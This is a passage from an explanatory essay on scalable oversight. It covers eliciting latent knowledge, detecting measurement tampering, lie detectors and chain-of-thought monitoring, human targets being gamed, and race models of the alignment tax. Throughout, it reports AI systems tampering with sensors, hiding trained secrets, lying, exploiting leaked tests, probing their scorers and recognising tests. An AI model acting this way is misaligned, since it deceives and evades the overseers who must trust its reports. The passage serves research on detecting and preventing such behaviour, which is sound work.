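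Christiano replied that the earlier piece described what an unaligned system would do, not the most likely outcome. He thought a typical failure would be a near miss, with weaker AI systems catching hints of corruption for a long time. He suggested that Shulman might instead be picturing a world where most outcomes are bad and the typical failure is total.

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, penalties stop the crude early cheating but also teach the models to avoid getting caught. Known cases of tampering would therefore become rarer before tampering became most dangerous, and a long period without them would be weak evidence of safety. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity test had tried to find out how their scorer worked.

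### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies tampering through an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and devices to protect a diamond, and the owners watch through a camera. A predictor inside the system takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, and the system searches for the actions whose video they would rate best.

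Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the lens, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that the screen would be there. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such information.

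The obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Trainers teach it with cases they fully understand, perhaps ones where a weak AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are easy to spot. They hope the reporter will then answer honestly in cases they don't understand.

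Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the relevant information in the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | The trainers' label |
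|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a badly fitted screen | No | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft perfectly | No | Yes | Yes, by mistake |

Training compares the reporter's answers with the labels. Both reporters are right in the first three cases, so the labels don't favour either. Trainers try to leave out cases like the last one, but if one slips in, they label it wrongly and training favours the human simulator, which makes the same mistake. The vault's AI could then tamper in any way that fools people.

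### Two training strategies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker tries to describe a plausible world where it produces a dishonest reporter. They reject the strategy if the breaker finds even one such world, because they want a method that still works when AI is far more capable than people.

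One strategy is to give the trainers better information. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other trainers, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose people could think of a hundred software weaknesses in the camera. The operator uses one of them, and an observer who checks three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred would do as well in training as an honest reporter.

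So the builder gives people AI assistants that extend what they understand, trained by methods such as debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. The breaker replies that the assistants may still know less than the predictor, because training a network to predict can take far fewer resources than acquiring the same knowledge through anything like science. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed people that the available resources allow, and would answer every training question correctly. It would fail when the vault's AI used a fact about transistors, unknown to those people, to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

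This counterexample matters especially for the proposed remedy for Christiano's economy because it applies even if debate and amplification work as well as their inventors hope. It assumes that the solution must cost little more than training the unsafe system. A city willing to spend many times more on assistants than on its police system might avoid the problem, but neighbouring cities might deploy unsafe systems in the meantime.

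The builder can also penalise reporters for how they reach their answers, without changing the training data. An honest reporter should be able to answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond. A human simulator needs the rest of the predicted video, in case the thief's screen tears an hour later and reveals the theft. Trainers could therefore favour reporters that need less computation, including the predictor's computation up to the point where the reporter reads its state.

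The breaker imagines a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, the predictor's computation can already show that viewers will see nothing wrong, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A dishonest reporter can answer "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it stayed, which is quicker than working out whether the diamond will stay. Such a reporter would pass the test but miss a theft hidden by the tampered camera.

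Christiano and colleagues find similar faults in several other penalties, although they think some make dishonesty harder. In 2021, Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into a theorem. They represent the system's environment as a diagram of variables, some of which the developers can observe. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports that record temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody records sunshine, so the developers can't reward the AI for being right about it, even though it affects the measurements and the AI may be able to infer it.

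They prove that no training strategy that depends only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Developers can give an agent a reason to answer honestly during training, but an agent that learned to give the answers its evaluators would accept could earn the same rewards. The theorem doesn't show how often training goes wrong, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals as well as its answers.

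*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes that developers train a model under evaluators of varying quality, tell it how good each evaluator is, and then ask the deployed model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. For the vault, this would mean training for an owner with one camera, then for an owner with ten, and finally asking for the answer that would satisfy an owner who sees everything. But the model may have learned only to predict what a person with more cameras would conclude, and that person might not understand transistors either.

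### How much models give away

These arguments concern the worst case, but experiments can measure how often existing models reveal their latent knowledge. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provided an early benchmark. One of its four datasets turns the vault into short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a list that contains a diamond. Three checks measure the vault's hardness, its shine and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber leaves a rock as hard as a diamond and the protector's code has overwritten the other two checks, so all three pass even though the diamond is gone.

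The researchers trained small language models to predict the results of the checks, then tried to turn them into detectors without using labels for which of the harder examples were fake. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5.

One technique looked for cases where the checks disagreed, on the theory that partly successful tampering resembles successful tampering. It did best on a dataset of stories in which an AI has a profit target and sometimes forges a bank's website to fool an auditor, but it was still far from perfect. This somewhat supports Christiano's expectation that corruption leaves hints. But the researchers constructed the fakes, and no AI had learned to hide its traces.

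On a dataset of incorrect programs that pass their tests, no technique performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to how hard the task was for their models. Another reason may be that some of these cases are honest divergence. In their example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first one, and so passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Both test results are accurate, so there is no tampering for a detector to notice.

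In more recent experiments, researchers train a model to keep a secret and then try to extract it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained one model to treat its user as a woman, or as a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender. They trained another to follow coded instructions without revealing them, and a third to hint at a word without saying it. A smaller model then had to guess each secret.

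The best methods needed no access to the models' internals. The auditor wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish the sentence, or had the model write the user's side of the conversation. These methods revealed the gender and the coded instruction more than 90 percent of the time, but worked less well on the forbidden word. Tools that analyze the model's internal activity also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without activating its knowledge of the secret, so the tools may have nothing to detect at that moment. An overseer might do better by questioning a system while it is using the hidden information, for instance while the police system is choosing which footage to show.

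These models acquired their secrets in a single round of training, which may make the secrets easier to find than ones that arise in a large commercial system. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead uses models that already give untruthful answers on censored topics, and reports that asking the same model to judge its own answer is a strong way to detect its lies. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke (2026) made the test harder by training models to find security flaws in code but withhold them when they think the overseer doesn't know the answer. The strongest of these resists questioning substantially better than earlier models while keeping its skill. High success rates on models that reveal their secrets easily may therefore be weak evidence about a system like the sensor builders in Christiano's 2021 story.

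### Lie detectors and written reasoning

An overseer who can't extract the truth from a system might still detect when it is lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. When a prompt told models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. This is encouraging because people will find the most capable systems hardest to judge.

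Training a model to lie gave different results. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite, and they found little evidence that earlier test models believed the opposite of their false statements. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One assumed that a user was a woman and used feminine endings when translating the user's message into French, then denied knowing the user's gender.

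On these models, the median accuracy of detectors that relied on internal activity or on the probabilities of the model's answers fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. This measure weights lies and honest answers equally, so random guessing scores 0.50. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help auditors as one tool among several but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

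Monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, worked better. An AI judge that read this reasoning scored 0.82. But the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by finding them in the reasoning, which selected for models that such a judge could catch. They say this explains part of the high score. Cywiński and colleagues cite tests in which other models exploited leaked test cases for coding problems without disclosing it. An overseer therefore learns much more from finding a plan to deceive in the reasoning than from finding nothing. And if developers reward reasoning for looking innocent, the reasoning becomes another proxy.

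*Telling FIBS* (2026) looked for lies without this help. It removed the chain of thought of eight models with hidden goals and asked each model whether it had responded truthfully. Two detectors that read internal activity reached median AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.91, and the models' own answers reached 0.91. These scores look much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, partly because AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases and doesn't require choosing a threshold for calling a response a lie.

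The results are weaker when a detector has to decide whether to flag an answer. If no more than 2 percent of honest answers may set off an alarm, the three methods catch 43, 40 and 39 percent of lies. Suppose a city's automated services make 10,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. The best method catches 43 lies, misses 57 and raises 198 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five is genuine. The council could investigate all 241 alarms, and repeated lies would probably come out in time, but a single lie about who controls the cameras would more likely than not go undetected.

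### Which failures each tool can reach

ELK is best suited to cases of tampering. Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge formally, but one sign they give that a model knows a fact is that tracking it helps the model do well at its training task. A system that fakes what the cameras show has to track what they would otherwise show. Independent sensors and advance approval of plans would also help, because they make deception harder or less rewarding. For the factory and the drones, an honest reporter would probably be enough if we could train one.

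Honest divergence often fails that test. A pricing system needs to predict whether shoppers will come back, but it may never need to represent whether they will regret what they bought. If it does represent regret, perhaps because regretful shoppers leave, ELK could reveal it, and debate or amplification could help people work out how much it matters. If it doesn't, ELK has nothing to elicit, and debate or amplification can help only if people and their assistants can work out for themselves whether shoppers will regret their purchases.

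The mixed cases lie at the edge of what ELK aims to cover. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter that can distinguish people who are really happy from actors trained to look happy on camera. But they consider only questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. In one of their examples, tiny machines in a man's brain make him pick 7 when a friend asks for a random number. Their reporter could fairly call the choice random, since people have no better explanation for it. Influence that works through many small nudges, each no stranger than an ordinary change of mind, might also pass as normal. This could produce the false sense of security described in Christiano's 2019 essay.

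Questioning a system cannot reveal an effect that no system has represented. Suppose automated shops gradually weaken a town's habit of neighbours helping one another, and no model has ever needed to predict this. Even if every reporter were honest and every debater did its best, the harm would stay hidden until somebody thought to study it. Better assistants might think of the question and suggest the study sooner.

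These tools also cannot settle disagreements about what is good. Christiano and colleagues set aside the complexity of human values. They hope that AI systems can keep people safe and leave their options open, so that people's wiser future selves can decide what they want. Each person would use ELK to choose a trustworthy successor, often themselves a day later, who would choose the next, and so on. This plan assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy and that people can wait without much harm. It also leaves open how to combine the judgements of successors who disagree.

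## What targets in schools, hospitals and pollution control show about better measurement

Teachers, doctors, police officers and mayors have worked under numerical targets for decades. Some have falsified the numbers, and others have met their targets honestly but neglected work the targets didn't measure. Governments have often responded by improving the measurements. The results are the closest thing available to a field test of scalable oversight as a remedy for AI economies that optimize proxies.

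### Two laws about targets

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, stated his law in a talk at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* gives the talk's title as "Problems of Monetary Management". He was discussing monetary targeting, then a new doctrine, and remarked that a pattern found in past figures "will tend to collapse" when the authorities try to use it as a means of control. The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces his later account, in which he says he intended this as a humorous throwaway line. The more careful observation behind it was that the oil shock, high inflation and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened the old relationships anyway, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. The untargeted measures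 served as a rough comparison group.

According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have noticed the problem earlier. In his version, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. These two effects are close to measurement tampering and honest divergence, respectively.

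Campbell gave examples of both. Some American police forces, judged on the share of crimes they solved, recorded certain complaints only after solving them. In the Soviet Union, factories with targets set by weight made the heaviest items they could, such as large nails, and those with targets set by number made small ones. The reported weights and counts could still be accurate. One employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, so they rushed through interviews. Rating them by the number of people they placed in jobs was closer to the real goal, but they then concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

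Campbell also compared Chicago's vote count with its census. People trusted the census more, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while officials had hardly used the census figures for anything. If so, a measurement's accuracy can depend more on what people stand to gain or lose from it than on its safeguards. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

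### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when only part of a job is measurable. One of their examples is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which tests can measure, and creative thinking, which they can't. The school pays a salary plus a bonus, a, for each point of measured performance. The best bonus is

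a = (B₁ − B₂ × s) / (1 + r × σ² × k)

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for creative thinking. For each extra unit of effort on basic skills, the teacher withdraws s units from creative thinking, so the top line is the net gain from an extra unit of measured effort. In the bottom line, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of chance in the test results, and k describes how quickly extra work on basic skills becomes a burden.

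Suppose B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8, s is 0.5, r is 1 and k is 0.75. If σ² is 1, the best bonus is 6 / 1.75, or about 3.4. With a perfect test, σ² is zero and the best bonus rises to 6, so better measurement justifies stronger incentives. But if creative thinking is worth 20 instead of 8, the numerator becomes 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, and the best bonus is zero however accurate the test is. Above 20, the school should ideally penalise high scores. The result assumes that teachers put some effort into creative thinking without extra pay.

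In a second example, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to work carefully, which is hard to check. Suppose the builder is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, and the value of the job is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care. If the homeowner asks for four hours of each, the value is 16. If the contract adds any bonus for speed, the builder spends every hour on speed, and the value is zero. Recording the finishing date more precisely would not change this. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in such a case a fixed wage is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Here they assume that the builder finds an hour of either task equally tiring, which exaggerates how completely people abandon unrewarded work.

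Some evidence comes from real contracts. Bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, and rare in home remodelling. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, typically keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentives at all. A manager on commission would neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which an owner has reason to look after. These patterns fit the theory, though other explanations are possible.

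Applied to Christiano's economy, the model suggests that a supermarket chain with accurate profit figures but little knowledge of its customers' welfare gains nothing by measuring profit more accurately. It should either learn to judge customers' welfare, which scalable oversight offers a way to do, or train its pricing system less strongly on profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the others to another, so that strong incentives for the measurable tasks don't draw effort away from the rest. A chain could do this with stocktaking and customer advice, but not with pricing, because the same price determines both the profit and the customer's bill.

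### Who reads the air monitor

Pollution is a good test of measurement because a falsified reading can be compared with the real air. From about 2008 to 2012, Chinese cities counted and reported their own "Blue Sky Days", and slides from a 2026 discussion, *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, cite research that found suspicious bunching of readings at the cutoff for a good day. The central government then required a national network of automated stations, which eventually had 1,497 stations in 367 cities.

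*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after each city automated its monitoring. Actual pollution should not change suddenly on the day of the switch, so a jump in the readings would show that the earlier ones had been too low. Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities whose air had been dirtier. After automation, people also searched online for face masks and air filters more often, which suggests that the false figures had left them less protected than they would have chosen to be. The study shows that automation made the readings more accurate, but not that it made the air cleaner.

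Local officials could still interfere with the automated stations. Some had workers spray water near the sensors, and in Xi'an officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes taking it out when the readings looked too low. So from 2016, the central government handed the stations to six private firms. It paid the firms itself and gave each one groups of cities scattered across the country, to make close ties with local officials less likely.

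Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities got around these safeguards by buying other things from the firm that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had given its assigned firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted, which depended partly on environmental results. After a contract, the pollution reported by the stations fell, but satellite measurements didn't change. Enforcement against air pollution also fell for firms within 15 kilometres of a station, while enforcement against noise and water pollution did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities collusion undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's improvement. This is a rough calculation in a working paper, and satellite measurements are much less precise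 than readings on the ground. Still, the sequence closely resembles Christiano's story of repeated repairs to a failing measure.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed the auditors' incentives and left the measuring technology alone. Factories there had to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm that they chose and paid themselves. The usual price was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably invented them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a new system, which had four parts:

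- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of doing the job properly.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest people. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues think the factories expected the regulator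 to receive reliable reports. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, which explains why those plants cut their pollution the most. The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, and the results may not hold in other industries or countries.

### Gaming in schools, cars and hospitals

In schools, the person who does the work often controls the measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina geography teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating. In Texarkana, contractors paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test, until an outside evaluator noticed. The contractors argued that raising scores on that test was exactly what they had agreed to do.

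In a 2003 study, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt analysed answer sheets from Chicago's schools to find classes with sudden jumps in scores and improbable patterns of identical answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators happened in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year, and found that even fairly small changes in incentives affected how much cheating occurred.

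A measurement can also be accurate and still miss most of what happens. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors take readings on only one day in six, on a published schedule. In 2021, Eric Zou used satellite data to show that the air near these monitors was dirtier on the days when they were off, particularly where a city risked breaking the legal standard. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Continuous monitoring would solve the problem that Zou found, and Volkswagen's software would have failed if the tests had looked like ordinary driving.

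The evidence on hospital targets is mixed. In the early 2000s, the English government told hospitals to treat and admit or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described large reported improvements in English health care alongside several kinds of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and some brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waits.

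Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later estimated that the four-hour target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes on average. It also led doctors to order more treatment and admit more people to costly hospital beds. Yet deaths among affected patients fell by 14 percent, which the researchers attributed mainly to the shorter waits. A target can therefore distort behaviour and still do a lot of good, if what it measures matters enough. But the early results are also good in Christiano's scenario, and the study can't show what would have happened under decades of stronger pressure.

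### What the targets leave out

In these cases, better measurement helped most when the existing readings were false, the measurer had no reason to please the person being measured, and somebody with authority used the results. Gujarat met all three conditions. In China, automation corrected the readings, but the later reform lost much of its effect where cities gave business to the companies monitoring them. Satellite readings were independent, but they change nothing unless someone acts on them.

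There is less reason to expect improvement in things nobody measures. In *The Aims of Public Policy Address*, a talk to new policy students in Chicago, Bueno de Mesquita (2013) warns that doctors rewarded for good outcomes may turn away the sickest patients. He also quotes a police chief's complaint about the CompStat crime figures: "We're not doing community policing now, we're doing CompStat." These examples illustrate the multitask model but don't measure how often the problem occurs.

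He also describes a subtler effect on the people who set the goals. Reports by the US Environmental Protection Agency often contain two lists of diseases that a pollutant may cause. The agency can put a cost on the diseases in the first list, so it includes them in its cost-benefit analysis. The diseases in the second list go into an appendix, and people rarely discuss them again. If most of a rule's benefit is in the second list, the agency may not propose the rule, because the White House office that reviews regulations would probably reject it. Measuring the first list better would make this worse, because the calculation would look more complete.

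Managers can forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and start treating it as the goal, a related mistake that Manheim calls strategy surrogation. This is a problem for scalable oversight because amplification and debate rely on a person's judgement of what matters. A council that has spent ten years reading excellent reports about recorded crime may no longer think to ask about anything else. But Bueno de Mesquita considers quantification essential because it forces people to define their questions and face trade-offs. Without figures, officials can defend a bad policy with sentiment and speculation.

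### Designing measures that are harder to game

Manheim advises anyone choosing a measure to imagine beforehand how people might exploit it, check regularly what behaviour it produces, and decide whether to measure at all. The paper also describes several design features for measures, each with a drawback.

| Feature | Why it makes gaming harder | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Several measures | A trick that raises one may not raise the others | They may share a weakness, as when pupils cheat on every test |
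| Secret measures | People can't aim at a measure they don't know | People work out over time what earns rewards |
| Choosing part of the measure afterwards | Overseers can discard a measure that someone has gamed | It delays feedback, seems unfair and gives the chooser room for favouritism |
| Random weights | Exploiting any one measure pays less on average | Rewards no longer match what matters most |
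| Human judgement | People notice things that counts miss | Workers flatter whoever rates them |
| A threshold instead of a maximum | Nobody gains by pushing the number further | People stop at the threshold, or treat a legal limit as a target |

Limits can encourage people to go right up to them. When regulators limited the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the limit as possible, which may have left them more tired than before. Manheim also suggests using a measure only to notice problems, with no reward attached, but people may not stick to this. England introduced a reading check for young children to find those who needed help, and it soon became a way to judge teachers and schools.

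Several of these drawbacks matter less when the worker is an AI system. Developers can hide a test, change how much each measure counts or decide afterwards which results to use without causing a dispute over fair pay. They can also train with one set of measures and evaluate with another, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiment with automated researchers. Flattery is still a problem, and so are shared weaknesses when the judges are copies of one model.

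### How far the comparison carries over to AI

AI systems may game measurements more thoroughly than officials do. An inspector can find cotton in a sampler, and the false readings in Gujarat were detectable because they clustered just below the limit. A system that has made millions of attempts could learn to produce false readings that are spread out as naturally as real ones. People also have motives besides meeting targets. The multitask model depends on this, because paying less for the measured task works only if workers will do some of the unmeasured task anyway, as when a builder takes care for a fixed wage or a teacher encourages curiosity for no extra pay. A system trained entirely on a score may have no such habits, though one that first learned from human writing and then received only light training on a score might keep some.

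However, AI can make checking much cheaper, which would let inspectors check more reports. Suppose a false report saves a factory 100,000 rupees, and an inspection always exposes it. If inspectors check one report in five, the fine has to exceed 500,000 rupees to make lying unprofitable. If they check every report, any fine above 100,000 is enough. Cameras and software could also remove the unmonitored days that Zou found. Overseers can test a copy of an AI system in thousands of invented situations, which they can't do with a mayor, though the system may recognise that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did. Cheap AI assistants might also help with the neglected tasks, by interviewing every patient about their care or reading every pupil's essay.

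China took years to move from self-reported pollution figures to automated stations and then to private operators, and AI systems could find ways around a measure in far less time. Developers could sometimes replace a measure just as quickly, but a change that needs a new law or the agreement of several cities would still be slow.

Cheaper checking doesn't make the checker independent. A company that sells a supermarket both its pricing system and the model that audits it has a reason to please the supermarket, just as the Chinese monitoring firms had a reason to please the cities that bought from them. Gujarat's auditors already had the equipment to measure pollution correctly, but they had no reason to report accurate readings until someone other than the factory paid them.

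## What oversight costs and whether competitors will pay

In the Gujarat experiment, a central fund paid for the better audits, so an accurate reading cost a factory no more in fees than a false one. A company that oversees its own AI systems more closely usually has to pay for that itself, while its rivals may spend nothing. The case for scalable oversight assumes that developers and their customers will use the methods despite the added expense.

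### Four kinds of cost

The alignment tax is how much more expensive, slower or less capable an aligned system is than the best unaligned one. For the supermarket chain and its pricing system, the tax has four parts.

| Part of the tax | Example | How often the chain pays |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | People and AI assistants judge thousands of practice policies | Once for each model, however many shops use it |
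| Running cost | A critic examines every price change | With every decision |
| Delay | Overseers spend three months testing the system before launch | Once for each launch |
| Lost capability | Overseers reject profitable plans that they can't understand | As long as the system is in use |

Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview of 11 proposals for safe advanced AI distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team that uses a method can keep up with teams that don't. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system is good enough for people who would otherwise buy an unsafe one. A method can have one without the other. Amplification could produce a fast model that still costs too much to train, because people must first split up so many questions. Approving plans in advance may add little to the cost of training, but it rules out moves like AlphaGo's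 move 37 unless someone can explain them.

In a 2019 talk, Christiano described two responses to the tax. Researchers can lower it by finding methods that sacrifice less, or people can get developers to accept it, for instance by persuading them to take the risk more seriously. Research on scalable oversight mostly tries to lower the tax, and on some tasks it might even make the tax negative. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment made the trained model more accurate, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to use it if the gain was worth the extra computing. This works when bad judgement also makes the product worse, but it wouldn't work for a pricing system that earns more by confusing customers, because better judgement would reduce the chain's profit.

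### Costs that compound

Suppose two firms of equal size both grow by 20 percent a year. One adopts oversight and pays for it in one of three ways. The table shows that firm's share of their combined market.

| Effect of oversight on the firm | Share after 5 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| It loses 10 percent once, then grows at 20 percent | 47% | 47% |
| It grows at 19 percent a year | 49% | 46% |
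| It grows at 10 percent a year | 39% | 15% |

The one-off loss does not grow over time. A slowdown of one percentage point in annual growth costs less at first but exceeds the one-off loss after about 13 years, while a slowdown of ten points is nearly ruinous. The cost of a delay depends on how fast the market is growing. A firm that waits six months is about 9 percent smaller than its rival if both grow at 20 percent a year, but 29 percent smaller if both double every year.

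Christiano and Andrew Critch disagreed in 2021 about which of these cases an AI economy would resemble. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the automated companies of Critch's "production web" outpace every company that automates less. Christiano replied in the comments that preserving human values would sacrifice very little efficiency, even over cosmological time, and pointed to an analysis by Carl Shulman. A company that works for its shareholders can build factories as fast as one that works for nobody, and pay the shareholders later. Christiano asked which decisions the shareholders' company would have to make differently. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he worried that in the early years, companies that pursue only more resources might quickly outcompete those with other aims.

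Christiano and Shulman are probably right about the cost of supporting people. If food and housing for a firm's owners take 5 percent of its output in the first year, and their cost stays the same, they take about 0.13 percent after 20 years of 20 percent annual growth. The owners can also postpone anything beyond their basic needs.

Checking decisions costs more as a firm grows, because a bigger firm makes more of them. Suppose the number of decisions could grow by 20 percent a year, but the firm can increase its human reviewers by only 10 percent. If it slows down to match its reviewers while its rival grows at 20 percent, it has 15 percent of the market after 20 years. If it keeps pace with the rival, its reviewers see only about one decision in six by then. The boards in Critch's scenario choose the second option, dropping their regular check-ins with automated chief executives to stay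 competitive.

Faster growth makes this worse. If the rival doubles every year and oversight limits the careful firm to 50 percent growth a year, the careful firm has 30 percent of the market after three years, the length of the transition in Christiano's 2021 story, and 19 percent after five. So Critch's worry is justified if oversight uses human time for every decision, but much less so if people judge a method once and AI systems then apply it with little further human time. Developers aim for this when they use amplification or debate to train a model on assisted judgements, though someone still has to check whether the trained model keeps behaving well.

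Losing market share matters less to an actor with a big lead. Shulman argued that a few governments are powerful enough to accept a large competitive disadvantage and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. In 2021 he put the combined economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. He accepted that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, suspected that aligned AI will always have some disadvantage. If so, it would need a significant head start over unaligned AI.

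### How much of a lead developers will spend on safety

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Shulman published a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Critch cites it as an example of a process in which any company that keeps its safety standards falls behind.

Each team's skill is equally likely to be any value from 0 to μ. The team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. Here e is enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

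Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. With n teams, each then chooses

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

If μ and e are both 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race. Extra safety benefits a team only if it wins, and a team expects to win one time in two against one rival but only one time in five against four.

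Now suppose that every team knows every other team's skill. The leading team can choose a safety level of at most its lead divided by e, because above that level the second-place team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. When μ and e are 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so average safety falls to 0.33 and 0.17. Knowing more about each other makes the teams less safe because those in a close race can see that it is close.

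Both of Christiano's responses to the alignment tax appear in the formula. Raising μ lowers the tax, because safety then sets a team back less relative to the differences in skill between teams. Lowering e makes teams mind losing less, so they are more willing to accept the tax. If μ rises to 5, two teams that know nothing about their skills choose complete safety. If they know their skills, the average chance of disaster is still 19 percent, because the teams are sometimes nearly level. Oversight with a lower alignment tax therefore helps a great deal, but a close race between well-informed rivals remains dangerous.

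The model leaves out much of a real market. It has one race and one prize, whereas companies release products every few months and can survive in second place. The teams can't make agreements or respond to how careful the others are.

### Lost capability and readable reasoning

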